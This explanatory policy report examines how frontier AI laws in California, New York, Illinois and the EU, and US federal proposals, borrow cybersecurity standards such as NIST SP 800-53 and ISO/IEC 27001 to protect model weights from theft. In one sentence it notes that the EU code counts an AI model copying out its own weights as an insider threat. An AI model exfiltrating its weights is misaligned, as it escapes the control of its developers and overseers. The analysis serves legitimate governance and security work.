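# Incorporating external cybersecurity standards by reference into frontier AI law

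## Model weights, security standards and laws that borrow them

A legislature incorporates an outside document by reference when it gives the document legal force by naming it in a law, without copying out its text. Much building law works this way. Legislators must now decide whether to do the same in frontier AI law, the new rules for companies that train the most capable AI models. Those companies hold model weights, which are files worth stealing. A law that requires a company to protect its weights must specify the protections, let the company choose them, or refer to an outside document that specifies them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the think tank CSIS that runs to June 2026, covers nine frontier AI frameworks, and all except a proposal by the developer Anthropic include some kind of security duty.

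### What a thief would take

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Each one scales a signal passing between artificial neurons, and together, as CSIS explains, they determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are stored as a file, which is terabytes in size for a frontier model. Someone who steals that file gets nearly everything that was expensive to produce without paying for the training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the copy, the thief needs some computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND estimated that the computing would cost under half a cent for about 750 words of text.

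A developer that offers its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, because it controls the machines the model runs on. It cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines, and it cannot get the copy back. Stolen weights keep working, because nobody can cancel them like a bank card or reset them like a password, and the thief can duplicate them like any other file. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It bases this count on press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

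The harm from stolen weights depends on the model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which, according to CSIS, could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. Restricting access to such a model achieves little if someone steals the weights. If a developer has already published a model's weights, there is nothing left to protect, and RAND excludes such models from its analysis.

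RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted the possible thieves of model weights into five grades of capability, from hobbyists to intelligence services. Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders are in the middle, and the experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also counts a model that copies out its own weights as an insider, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes. States are at the top because they can combine hacking with wiretaps, bribes and agents who apply for jobs. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

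RAND lists 38 routes to the weights, among them outdated software, bribery and armed break-in. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts' estimates of what is feasible were fairly similar for the weaker attackers and varied much more for the strongest. A standard depends on people agreeing about what works, so one meant to stop a criminal gang is likely to be better founded than one meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

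Model weights suit a legal duty in one respect. They are a discrete digital object that a company can keep on a small number of guarded servers, so an inspector could, in principle, find them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the research ideas behind a model, which are in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Standards, controls and who writes them

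A security standard is a document that sets out what organisations should do to protect their systems, in terms general enough for many of them to follow. Its basic unit is the control, which NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53, 2020) defines as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. Confidentiality means that only people with the right to read the information can do so, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it is there when people need it. Theft of model weights is a failure of confidentiality. The controls that RAND suggests for weights include physical security keys for logging in, a record of every sensitive interaction, guards at the data centre, and approval by more than one person for access.

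*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studied seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It distinguished prescriptive requirements, which fix how a company must apply encryption or limit access, from outcome-based ones, which let the company choose its means. RAND warns that a company can follow a very flexible framework and remain insecure, while a very prescriptive one can lead it to focus on a list rather than its own weak points.

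Who wrote the document also matters to a legislature. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has a statutory responsibility to develop security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, including minimum requirements. It wrote SP 800-53 in a working group with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and it invites public comment on its drafts. NIST publishes the document for free, claims no copyright in it in the United States, and says organisations outside government may use it voluntarily.

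The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations based in Geneva whose members come from national standards organisations. Their joint standard ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management, and companies often adopt it because customers ask to see a certificate. ISO and IEC hold the copyright and sell copies.

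RAND is a nonprofit research organisation, not a government agency or standards body. Its 2024 report sets out five security levels, each matched to a grade of attacker. RAND describes them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and wants them to inform a security team's decisions, not override them. It used its own judgement to reconcile its interviewees' views and cautions that not every expert supported every recommendation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scheme to research ideas in 2026, likewise call their framework descriptive. A legislature could still name the RAND levels in a law, but it would be giving them a legal force that RAND disclaimed.

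### How a law borrows a document

Building codes are an everyday example of incorporation by reference. In the United States, private associations write model construction codes. MTAS's *Adopting Building Codes by Reference*, a guide for cities in Tennessee, names the National Fire Protection Association and the International Code Council as the usual sources. According to the International Code Council's *Code Adoption Resources*, a government adopts a model code by enacting a law that incorporates it by reference. The council revises its codes every three years and publishes them in print and online. A state or city then reviews the new edition, adds any amendments it wants and passes a law that cites the code's title, edition and publication details. The law prints the local amendments in full but not the code itself, so a builder has to open the code book to find out how wide a staircase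 must be.

Ballotpedia's *Incorporation by reference* explains that, in US regulation, borrowed material has the same legal force as the rest of the rule, even though its text does not appear there.

A legislator who wants to protect model weights could write any of the following clauses, which are inventions for illustration:

- "A frontier developer shall ensure that no person copies unreleased model weights without the approval of two authorised employees."
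- "A frontier developer shall maintain security adequate to prevent the theft of unreleased model weights."
- "A frontier developer shall apply NIST SP 800-53, Revision 5, to every system that holds unreleased model weights."

The two-person rule is easy to understand and fairly easy to check, but it addresses only a small part of the problem. It offers some protection against a dishonest employee and very little against an attacker who takes over the server. The legislature would need to write a great many such rules to cover RAND's 38 routes, and would have to amend them as attackers changed their methods.

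The duty of adequate security covers every route of attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, but "adequate" is vague. RAND observes that organisations left to define their own security requirements can reach very different conclusions about what they need. A developer might learn what the clause meant only after a theft, from a regulator or a court. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, California's SB 53 handles this by requiring large developers to publish their security practices and holding them to what they publish. This leaves the content of those practices to the developer.

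A law can incorporate hundreds of pages of detail by naming SP 800-53 in a single line. Whether that detail helps prevent the theft of model weights depends on the contents of a document the legislature did not write.

### Why legislators borrow

The most obvious reason to borrow a standard is expertise. SP 800-53 is 492 pages long, with twenty families of controls ranging from access control to supply chain risk, and few legislative staffs could write anything like it. They would also have to keep it up to date. The International Code Council makes the same case for its codes, which it updates through a consensus process to reflect new knowledge about building safety.

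Consistency is a stronger reason to incorporate a standard in AI than in most industries, because AI developers do not currently agree on security practices. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which found that they draw on a mix of sources, including SP 800-53, the RAND report, guidance from the National Security Agency, an accountants' scheme called SOC 2 and the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. Published frameworks also differ over when a model needs tighter security and which controls to apply. A common requirement could also ease the competitive pressure to spend less on security. A company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that do not, but it has less reason to limit its spending if it trusts that they are under the same obligation.

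That argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence for its last step. Mitch and colleagues could not say which of the seven regimes produced the best security because they found so little public data on how secure the regulated companies were. Common standards plausibly make companies behave more alike, but it is harder to show that they make theft more difficult.

Legislators also borrow standards to keep the law short. Ballotpedia notes that the practice reduces how much material US federal agencies have to publish in their official registers. This is convenient for the drafter, but readers of the law have to find the standard elsewhere.

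### What a borrowing clause has to settle

Lawmakers who name an outside standard must first decide how binding to make it. SP 800-53 is voluntary for private companies on its own terms, but a statute could require them to follow it as written. A less demanding statute could, for example, require a developer only to explain how it took the standard into account, or offer legal protection to developers that follow it.

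Then they have to pick the document carefully. The invented clause above names SP 800-53, which is a catalogue of controls. Until 2020 it also contained baselines, the preselected sets of controls for systems of a given sensitivity. With Revision 5, NIST moved these into a separate document, SP 800-53B. A developer required to "apply" the catalogue alone could reasonably ask which controls the legislature meant.

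The invented clause also does not make clear whether it refers to one dated text (a static reference) or follows each new version (a dynamic one). In August 2025 NIST issued a minor release of SP 800-53 that added new controls and revised old ones but kept the name Revision 5, so it is unclear whether the clause covers those changes. Building law has examples of both kinds of reference. A California statute, as published by Public.Law, defines a model code to include the "latest edition" of several private codes. Most states and cities have adopted some version of the main building and electrical codes, but not necessarily the newest, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Incorporation by reference*.

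Some legislatures have settled in advance whose documents they will accept. The Maine Legislature's *§3003. Adoption of codes by reference* covers codes by federal and state agencies and by associations nationally recognised for setting standards in the field. A similar test for AI security would admit NIST and very probably ISO and IEC, but RAND would have trouble passing it because it is known for research. Passing such a test is weak evidence of quality, however. Mitch and colleagues cite one review which found that the electricity industry's own security standards missed some practices recommended by a leading standards organisation, and another which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade.

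The choice of standard also affects who can read the rules. Anyone can download SP 800-53 for free. A frontier developer can easily afford a copy of ISO/IEC 27001, but if a law named that standard, an employee or reporter who wanted to know what the developer had to do would need to buy one too.

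## How strongly frontier AI laws tie developers to outside standards

A law can mention a standard without making anyone follow it. Lawmakers can choose among five legal effects, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- A duty to describe: the developer publishes an account of how it uses standards, and may use very few.
- A duty to take into account: the developer must consider the standard when it designs its security, but may depart from it.
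- A safe harbour: nobody has to follow the standard, but a developer that does so gains a defence if a regulator accuses it of breaking some other rule.
- A presumption of conformity: the law imposes a general duty, such as adequate security, and the regulator assumes that a developer following the standard has met that duty unless there is evidence to the contrary.
- A duty to comply: departing from the standard is itself a violation.

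The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require a developer to describe its practices and then to follow that description. A standard that the developer freely chose to include can therefore bind it as firmly as if the legislature had named it.

### California

California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. Section 22757.12(a)(1) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but it does not name any standards or set a minimum number.

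A separate paragraph, (a)(7), requires the framework to describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against tampering or transfer by insiders or outsiders, but nothing connects it to the paragraph on incorporating standards. A company could therefore cover both topics by citing ISO/IEC 42001 for how it manages AI risk and no standard for how it secures its servers. It is less clear whether a company could report that it incorporates no standards at all. The word "incorporating" seems to assume that it uses some, but a company could plausibly describe its approach as reading the available standards and rejecting most of them.

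The company must also do what it describes, because the same section opens by requiring it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If the framework commits the company to applying SP 800-53 to every server that holds unreleased weights, the company has to do it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce this requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the same is true in New York and Illinois, and that none of the three laws lets private parties sue.

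SB 53 also bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The duty to comply has no such exception in that section. If a company's security team honestly but wrongly reported that every control was in place, the company could therefore defend its public statements but still be liable for the missing controls.

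In effect, the company does the incorporating, because it picks the document, the edition and the systems that the document covers, and the statute gives that choice legal force. The company must review the framework at least once a year and can change it without anyone's approval. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that found a control too expensive could therefore amend the framework first and drop the control afterwards, as long as it explained the change publicly.

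This gives a careful company a reason to be vague. Consider two invented sentences:

- "We apply the high baseline of SP 800-53B to all systems that hold unreleased model weights."
- "Our security programme draws on recognised standards, including SP 800-53."

An attorney general could check a promise to meet the high baseline control by control, and each gap would be evidence of a violation. It would be very hard to prove that a company had failed to "draw on" a standard. Most company lawyers would presumably prefer to say that the company draws on standards, even if its engineers meet the high baseline. Customers may push for precision, but the company can provide it in a private contract instead of a document that the state enforces.

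Redaction makes it even harder for the public to judge a developer against its framework, because the public may not know which controls the developer has promised. A developer may redact passages to protect its cybersecurity if it describes the kind of material removed and why, and keeps the full version for five years. This is reasonable, since a detailed account of a company's defences would help a thief.

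SB 53 gives standards two smaller roles, neither of which affects how a company secures its model weights. It encourages but does not require developers to make the disclosures in their model reports match or exceed industry best practices. It also directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to definitions such as "frontier model" so that they reflect, among other things, widely accepted national and international standards.

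### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, works much the same way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as sharing one regulatory template. DLA Piper (2026) finds them very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits, and says all three require developers to implement, comply with and publish a framework. On that account, a security standard cited in a developer's New York framework binds the developer in the same way as in California.

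Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), passed in 2026, repeats California's paragraphs on standards and on unreleased weights almost word for word. A company can face a civil penalty for failing to comply with its "own frontier AI framework," as well as for making false statements or missing audits.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed the act on July 6, 2026 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState adds that the audits start a year later. The enacted text also delays the duty to have a framework until January 1, 2028, but it sets no separate start date for the ban on false statements about a framework or the penalty for failing to follow one. A company that has already published a framework to satisfy California could therefore face liability in Illinois during 2027 for misdescribing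 its compliance with that framework, and arguably for failing to comply with it, before Illinois requires it to have one.

The audit is the main difference from California. Every year a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance with the section on frameworks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor may read the unredacted framework, though the developer can require that this happen on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy of it and a summary of the findings.

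Illinois's audit requirement matters for weight security because someone outside the company will compare the developer's promises with its practice. In California, the attorney general would probably have to learn of a missing control from a whistleblower or after a break-in. But the Illinois auditor tests compliance and is not required to judge whether the promised security is good enough, so a developer that fully keeps modest promises should get a clean report. The act also requires the auditor to have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It does not specifically require expertise in cybersecurity, which an auditor checking defences against theft would mostly need, though the general requirement of "demonstrated competence" may cover it.

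Illinois also holds auditors to outside rules, requiring audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" means the profession's rules for auditing financial statements, which do not cover how to examine an AI company's protections for model weights. TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, objected that no such national standards exist for frontier AI, but the legislature kept the phrase. TechNet had a point, because the clause gives legal force to standards that have not been written. The first auditors will probably adapt methods from financial and security auditing, which will then gradually become the generally accepted ones. MultiState notes that the delay leaves roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the audits will need.

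California and Illinois also let a state agency accept compliance with certain federal rules in place of the state's own, which raises separate questions about who writes the law.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado and Texas used stronger effects and named a specific document, but neither was trying to prevent the theft of weights.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as those about jobs or loans. A company that used such a system had to run a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a comparable framework. The company had to take these frameworks into account, but it could depart from NIST's text and argue that its programme was still reasonable. The act also offered a defence to companies that followed one of these frameworks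 and found and fixed their own violations. Colorado has since repealed the reference to these frameworks.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, uses outside standards in a safe harbour. The Act bans certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to incite people to harm themselves. A defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, a supplement to the AI Risk Management Framework, or with another recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Act does not require companies to adopt the NIST profile.

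The more liability a safe harbour protects against, the stronger a developer's incentive to qualify for it. The Texas act creates no duty to secure model weights, so frontier developers gain nothing under it by improving their defences against theft. A legislature that wanted to use a safe harbour to improve weight security would first have to make developers liable for losing weights.

### The European Union

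Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations falls into this category. The duty applies regardless of what the provider has published. A developer that promised little and did little could therefore satisfy SB 53 but would breach Article 55, and the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

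"Adequate" is the kind of vague word that outside documents are supposed to fill in, and the act gives providers three ways to show that they have met the duty:

- They can follow a harmonised standard. Article 40 attaches a presumption of conformity to standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal, as far as those standards cover the duty.
- They can rely on a code of practice drawn up under Article 56, until a harmonised standard is available.
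- They can demonstrate some other adequate means of compliance, which the Commission then assesses.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a weaker legal effect than a harmonised standard. Article 55 of the AI Act lets a provider use the code to demonstrate compliance, but grants a presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a harmonised standard. The difference is mostly theoretical for now, because the harmonised standards are running late and the code has to serve in their place. Signing the code is voluntary, and most leading Western developers did so in 2025. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

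Under Commitment 6 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories promise adequate protection against unauthorised access and theft over a model's whole life. Models less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download are exempt. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects given what its models can do.

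Measure 6.2 then requires mitigations that meet the goal, including those in Appendix 4. These include a register of the devices and places where weights are stored, encryption, background checks on staff and security reviews by outsiders. A signatory may replace a listed mitigation with an alternative that achieves the same objective, so the code combines the two styles that Mitch and colleagues distinguished, prescriptive and outcome-based. The code's drafters wrote their own security rules instead of importing a catalogue such as SP 800-53.

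The RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, has a minor role in the code. Measure 7.3(3)(c) requires signatories to describe, in their reports to the regulator, how their security compares with relevant standards and guidance, and cites the RAND report as an example. A signatory could report that it falls short of a particular RAND level without breaching the code, provided that it met its own Security Goal and the objectives in the appendix.

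The third draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in March 2025, would have required signatories to meet at least RAND's SL3 or an equivalent. SL3, the middle level of RAND's scale, is meant to protect against criminal gangs and malicious insiders. The requirement would have made a level defined in a research report a legal minimum for every signatory. The final version, published in July 2025, dropped the minimum but kept the reporting clause.

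The final code does not explain the change. One plausible reason, suggested by RAND's caveats, is that RAND had not written the levels as a compliance regime, and a regulator would have had to decide whether a given set of defences could probably stop a criminal gang. Another is that developers had an obvious interest in a more flexible text. The substance changed less than the deletion of "SL3" might suggest. Measure 6.1 requires every signatory to consider largely the same attackers that SL3 was meant to stop, but the signatory now decides how capable those attackers are likely to be.

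The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, still draws mainly on the third draft of the code. A developer that copied its security section would need to check that section against the final version.

### Federal proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no frontier AI law of this kind. The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* page listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

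Much of the bill follows the state laws, but where California and Illinois refer to national and international "standards", the bill consistently refers to widely accepted "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". It makes the same change in its audit clause, which otherwise closely follows the one in Illinois. The new wording avoids TechNet's objection because it does not imply that national standards exist, but it is also vaguer and gives auditors even less guidance.

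In other respects the bill is stricter:

| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content for weight security | None | None | A Commerce Department official would set it |
| Outside check on compliance | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Theft of weights is a reportable incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
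| Maximum civil penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million per violation per day |

Under the two state laws, if a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone had already been hurt. The state might then never learn that the company had broken its security promises. The FRONTIER Act removes the requirement that someone be hurt.

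The bill's minimum requirements would depart further from the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for every part of a framework, including the cybersecurity of nonpublic weights, and would have to review them at least once a year. Developers' frameworks would have to conform to these requirements, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors. The Under Secretary could write security rules from scratch or refer to SP 800-53. Either way, developers would have a duty to comply with requirements chosen by an official rather than by the developers themselves.

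The bill would also require a "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which the bill defines as reducing risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this design because it stays flexible and does not write detailed technical standards into law.

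This flexibility means that two developers could face different tests of the same defences, because each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary, who grants the licences, would have to find every element of a verifier's plan adequate and would need some standard to judge it by. For weight security, that might well be an existing standard. The bill moves the choice of standard from Congress to the Under Secretary and the verifiers.

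If enacted, the bill could also displace the state provisions described above. Trahan's office says it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and that this clause is aimed at laws like California's, New York's and Illinois's.

Senators have discussed a more general duty. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that they were debating whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Standards could matter under such a law even if it did not mention them, because American courts usually treat industry practice as evidence of whether someone took reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. In the classic case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court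 held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them. By the same reasoning, a developer could point to its use of SP 800-53 as evidence of care, and a court could still find that protecting a very dangerous model required more.

In October 2026 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for governing frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Stiffler (2026) reports in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* that they include mandatory safety standards and continuous independent testing. The principles are for future legislation and aren't yet binding on anyone.

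Of the proposals, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an outline with no named author, date or bill number, would rely most on government standards. It would have NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies sort AI models into hazard levels and set required safeguards for each level. It cites as precedents the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners working inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft.

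On its face, this is a duty to comply with an outside document that does not exist yet. The outline sets out liability and penalties in its section on military and intelligence AI, for companies that conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems. But it does not specify what would happen to a developer with no defence contracts whose safeguards fell below its model's hazard level. Six months is also a short time for that many agencies to agree, particularly on how to stop the strongest attackers, where the experts RAND interviewed differed most.

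### One lapsed certificate under each law

Suppose a developer's framework says, "We maintain ISO/IEC 27001 certification for the systems that store our unreleased model weights." This sentence is invented, but it would fit in, for example, the section on managing security risk in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A year later, the certificate expires and the developer doesn't renew it, but its engineers keep all the same protections running.

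In California, the company has probably failed to comply with its own framework, because "maintain" is a promise about the future. This holds even though the weights are as safe as before, since the company promised a certificate as well as the protections behind it. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on the violation's severity, and the penalty for a lapse that left the protections intact would presumably be at the low end. If the company had noticed in time, it could have removed the sentence from its framework and, if the change was material, published a justification.

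Slightly different wording would change the result. If the framework had said "we received ISO/IEC 27001 certification in 2026", the sentence would have remained true after the lapse. The attorney general would then have to argue that leaving it on the website misled people about the company's current security, and the company could respond that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. If the framework had described the company's security as "informed by" ISO/IEC 27001, the attorney general would have almost no case.

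The result would probably be the same in New York as in California, because the two laws match closely. The legal question is also the same in Illinois, but from 2028 the lapse would be much harder to overlook there, because an auditor who read the sentence would ask for the certificate. If the auditor considered the lapse a material deviation, the audit report would have to describe and explain it, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

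Under the FRONTIER Act, the size of the possible penalty would change most. If a court treated the lapse as a single violation lasting 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. The developer might also have breached the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, but only if these included certification.

In the EU, the lapse of a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate would not by itself breach Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires adequate protection but not a certificate. The developer would also have no presumption of conformity to lose, because the EU has not listed ISO/IEC 27001 in the Official Journal as a harmonised standard for this duty. A signatory of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice would still have a problem, because it has committed to implementing its own framework, and it would have to stop citing the certificate in its reports to the regulator. A developer that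 had not signed might be worse off, because it has to prove that its security is adequate without relying on the code and would have lost one of its more convenient pieces of evidence.

The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate probably did not protect the developer under Texas law, because the state's safe harbour covers frameworks for managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security in general.

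## What NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 require, and how well they fit weight theft

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of safeguards from which an organisation selects, while ISO/IEC 27001 sets rules for running a security programme and lets the organisation decide which safeguards the programme needs. A law requiring developers to follow SP 800-53 therefore leaves different questions open from one requiring ISO/IEC 27001.

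### How SP 800-53 works

Each of the catalogue's 20 families of controls has a two-letter code, such as AC for access control. AC-3, for example, requires a system to enforce the organisation's decisions about who may use what. Many controls have enhancements, numbered in brackets, which strengthen the control or add to it. AC-3(2) requires two authorised people to approve certain actions. An organisation that adopts an enhancement must also implement the control it belongs to. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023) puts the total number of controls at 1,000, evidently counting enhancements.

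Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. NIST illustrates this with AU-4, which requires enough storage to keep activity logs for as long as the organisation's own rules require. A company can therefore comply with AU-4 whether it keeps its logs for a week or for five years. Once the organisation fills in a blank, its answer becomes part of the control that assessors test the system against.

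Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020) provides low, moderate and high baselines as starting points, which organisations adapt to their circumstances. A federal agency rates how much harm would follow if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and the highest of the three ratings determines the baseline.

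heuristiqs' *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) and cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map* both count 149 controls in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate one and 370 in the high one, including enhancements. The weights of a frontier model would presumably call for the high baseline, because their theft could do severe harm. But even the high baseline contains little more than a third of the catalogue. An organisation gets the rest only if it decides to add them.

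After choosing a baseline, the organisation tailors it. It can drop a control that does not apply, such as a rule about wireless networks in a building that has none. If a control is infeasible or too expensive, it can substitute another that gives comparable protection. It also sets any values that the controls leave open and adds controls for threats that the baseline does not cover. NIST lets organisations weigh cost, schedule and performance in these decisions, but they may not remove controls arbitrarily. They must record a reason for each removal and have responsible officials approve it. Those officials are government employees in a federal agency but would be the company's own managers in an AI company.

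### What a law has to add to "shall comply with SP 800-53"

Read literally, a duty to comply with SP 800-53 would cover every control in the catalogue. A frontier developer would have to protect its equipment against electromagnetic pulses (PE-21) and publish the notices that federal agencies issue about their records on individuals (PT-6). Courts are unlikely to insist on that. The developer could argue that, because NIST itself likens the catalogue to a toolbox, complying means choosing suitable controls. The law would then let the developer decide almost entirely for itself which controls to apply.

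Naming the high baseline solves much of this problem, but the law also has to address tailoring. All three baselines include PL-11, a control that requires the organisation to tailor its baseline. A law that imposes the high baseline therefore also requires the developer to adjust it. But NIST tells organisations not to use tailoring to remove controls that they need to meet a legal requirement. A developer that dropped a control would cite PL-11, and the regulator would reply that the law had made the whole baseline a legal requirement.

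A flat ban on tailoring would be a poor solution because every baseline includes IA-2(12), which requires systems to accept the smart cards that the US government issues to its staff. A private AI company doesn't need this control. A more sensible law would let developers omit or replace controls but require someone outside the company to approve important changes.

The same ambiguity weakens a developer's promise to apply the high baseline when it makes that promise in a framework under California's SB 53. If the attorney general found missing controls, the developer could defend many of the omissions with a tailoring record signed by its own managers.

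Someone then has to set the values that the controls leave blank. AC-2(12), which is only in the high baseline, requires an organisation to monitor accounts for atypical use, but the organisation defines "atypical". A company could define it as logging in from two countries within an hour. It would then detect some stolen passwords but miss an employee who copied a file from their usual desk. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, sets many of these values itself so that cloud companies cannot choose convenient ones.

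A more complete clause, again invented, might read:

- "A frontier developer shall apply the high baseline of NIST SP 800-53B to every system that stores or runs unreleased model weights. The Department shall set the values that the baseline leaves to the organisation. A developer may omit or replace a control only with the Department's approval."

This clause is still short, but it would give the Department a lot of work because the high baseline contains hundreds of blanks. The Department might also fill some of them with worse values than a competent security team would have picked. It could reduce the work by setting only the values that bear directly on theft and leaving the rest to developers.

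### How ISO/IEC 27001 works

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an "information security management system", which is a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for managing security and not a piece of software. Under the 2022 edition, a company that wants to conform has to:

1. Define the scope of the system, meaning the parts of the business, the locations and the technology that it covers.
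2. Assess the risks to information within that scope, using criteria that the company sets.
3. Decide how to treat each risk, for example by adding controls, stopping the risky activity or accepting the risk.
4. Compare its chosen controls with the 93 in Annex A, to make sure that it has not overlooked any that it needs.
5. Write a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs, explains why it needs them, records whether they are in place and justifies leaving out any from Annex A.

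The company then has to run internal audits, have senior management review the results and correct whatever has gone wrong.

Annex A resembles the SP 800-53 catalogue but is much shorter, and most of its controls are only a sentence or two long. A company can design its own controls or take them from elsewhere, including from SP 800-53, and can omit an Annex A control if it can justify doing so. A separate document, ISO/IEC 27002, explains how to implement the controls, but a company does not have to follow it to be certified. ISO/IEC 27001 has no equivalent of NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, so it sets no fixed minimum of controls for a system that holds something very dangerous.

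Private certification bodies issue the certificates, not ISO or IEC. Their auditors first review the company's documents, then check how the system works in practice by interviewing staff and examining samples of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter audits at least once a year.

A valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way. Someone is responsible for security, the company has written down its risks, and an outside auditor has looked for evidence that the company follows its own documents. This helps because a company that has never listed its servers is unlikely to protect them well.

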